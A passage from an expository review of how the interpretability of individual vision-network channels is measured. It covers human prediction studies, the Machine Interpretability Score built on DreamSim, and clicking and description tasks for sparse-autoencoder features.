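A selection can pass all these tests and still be useless to a person who cannot tell what the channels respond to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could tell what a unit responds to, using 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks, most of them convolutional. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

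Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time in every network when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were feature visualizations. No newer network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, the smallest of the nine.

The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method, the researchers also used images from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit strongly. Performance dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to understand at the extremes were not reliably easy to understand with these less extreme images. A person who has studied a channel's top images may therefore know little about how it responds to other images,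 as Cammarata's work on the curve detector suggested.

Participants can also do better than chance on this task without seeing what strongly activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer, presumably because they could rule out whichever new image looked like the weakly activating examples.

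In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, since it scores 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scores 23 above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. Both networks cover about 57% of the distance from their baseline to a perfect score, so the safer conclusion is that the task can't distinguish how interpretable they are.

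### Measuring interpretability without people

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000, by the estimate in the 2023 study. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, the program computes

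$$\Delta=\text{mean similarity to the strong examples}-\text{mean similarity to the weak examples}$$

If $\Delta_+$ belongs to the image that really activates the unit more and $\Delta_-$ to the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$\sigma\bigl(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose that the first image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of examples, and the second has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program favours the correct image. The *Machine Interpretability Score* is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

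The score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for individual units. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on high-scoring units and worst on low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85. This is strong evidence that the score predicts performance on the task. The score probably also reflects the shortcut, since the program compares images with the weak examples just as people can.

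The team applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower. In an exploratory comparison, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original units, so regrouping channels may not make them easier to understand.

The team's most useful result for channel selection comes from tracking a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined while accuracy kept rising. A channel can therefore be easy to understand without doing anything useful. The score can help decide which channels on a short list to inspect first, but ranking channels by it would favour simple ones.

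Colin and colleagues avoid the shortcut by not offering a choice between two images. In one of their tasks, participants see examples of what a feature responds to and then click where they expect it to respond in a new image. If $q$ is the percentile of the response at the clicked position, and $q_\mu$ is the percentile of the image's mean response, a click above the mean scores

$$0.5+0.5\,\frac{q-q_\mu}{1-q_\mu}$$

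A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 in an image whose mean response is at the 70th percentile. In the other task, participants describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers measure how well the descriptions fit the images and agree with one another.

They tested sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers rather than channels from convolutional networks. Unlike the earlier studies, they chose features by importance, taking the three that contributed most to the network's answer for each of 559 images. Typical clicking scores ranged from 71% to 86%, where 50% is chance, so people can often locate what an important feature responds to. People did better in both tasks with networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas. However, the 2023 study found no reliable link like this for individual units, and a clicking task may favour compact features.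 It is therefore unclear whether compactness makes a channel easier to understand or only easier to point at.

Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. DINOv2's features got the highest confidence ratings of the six networks, but the lowest clicking scores and the least agreement between descriptions. Asking people whether they understand a channel therefore can't replace testing whether they can predict its response.
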